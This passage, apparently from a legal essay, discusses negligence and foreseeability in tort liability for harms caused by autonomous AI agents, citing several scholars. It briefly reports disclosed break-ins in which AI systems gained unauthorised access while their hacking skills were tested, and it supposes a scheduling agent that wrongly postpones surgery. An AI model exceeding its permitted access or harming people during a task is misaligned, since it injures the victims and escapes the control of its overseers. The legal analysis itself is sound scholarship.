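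Later writers have mostly focused on the developer. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that companies often claim they can't know how their algorithm reached a harmful decision. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, replies that this opacity is partly the developers' choice, since they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making a system understandable. He proposes that when autonomous AI agents injure people, American courts should ask whether the general category of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. If a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly postponed an urgent heart operation, the test would be met if it was foreseeable that a malfunctioning agent could injure a patient.

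This would remove one of the developer's defences without proving that the developer was careless. Under Abungu's proposal, courts would still examine the facts in detail to decide whether the developer breached its duty and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury. His answer is compatible with much of Selbst's argument, since a doctor who could not have caught an error may have relied on a developer who could have found it with more testing.

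The question is harder for AI agents because, as Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI*, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Selbst thought in 2020 that unexpected kinds of harm would become a problem only with more autonomous, general-purpose systems. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed came from such systems, but unauthorised access is a foreseeable result of testing hacking skills, even if nobody foresaw how it would happen.

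The harm in that case was not physical, which can make a negligence claim harder to bring. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Under that rule, the resemblance would give victims more grounds to sue and would not excuse the developer.
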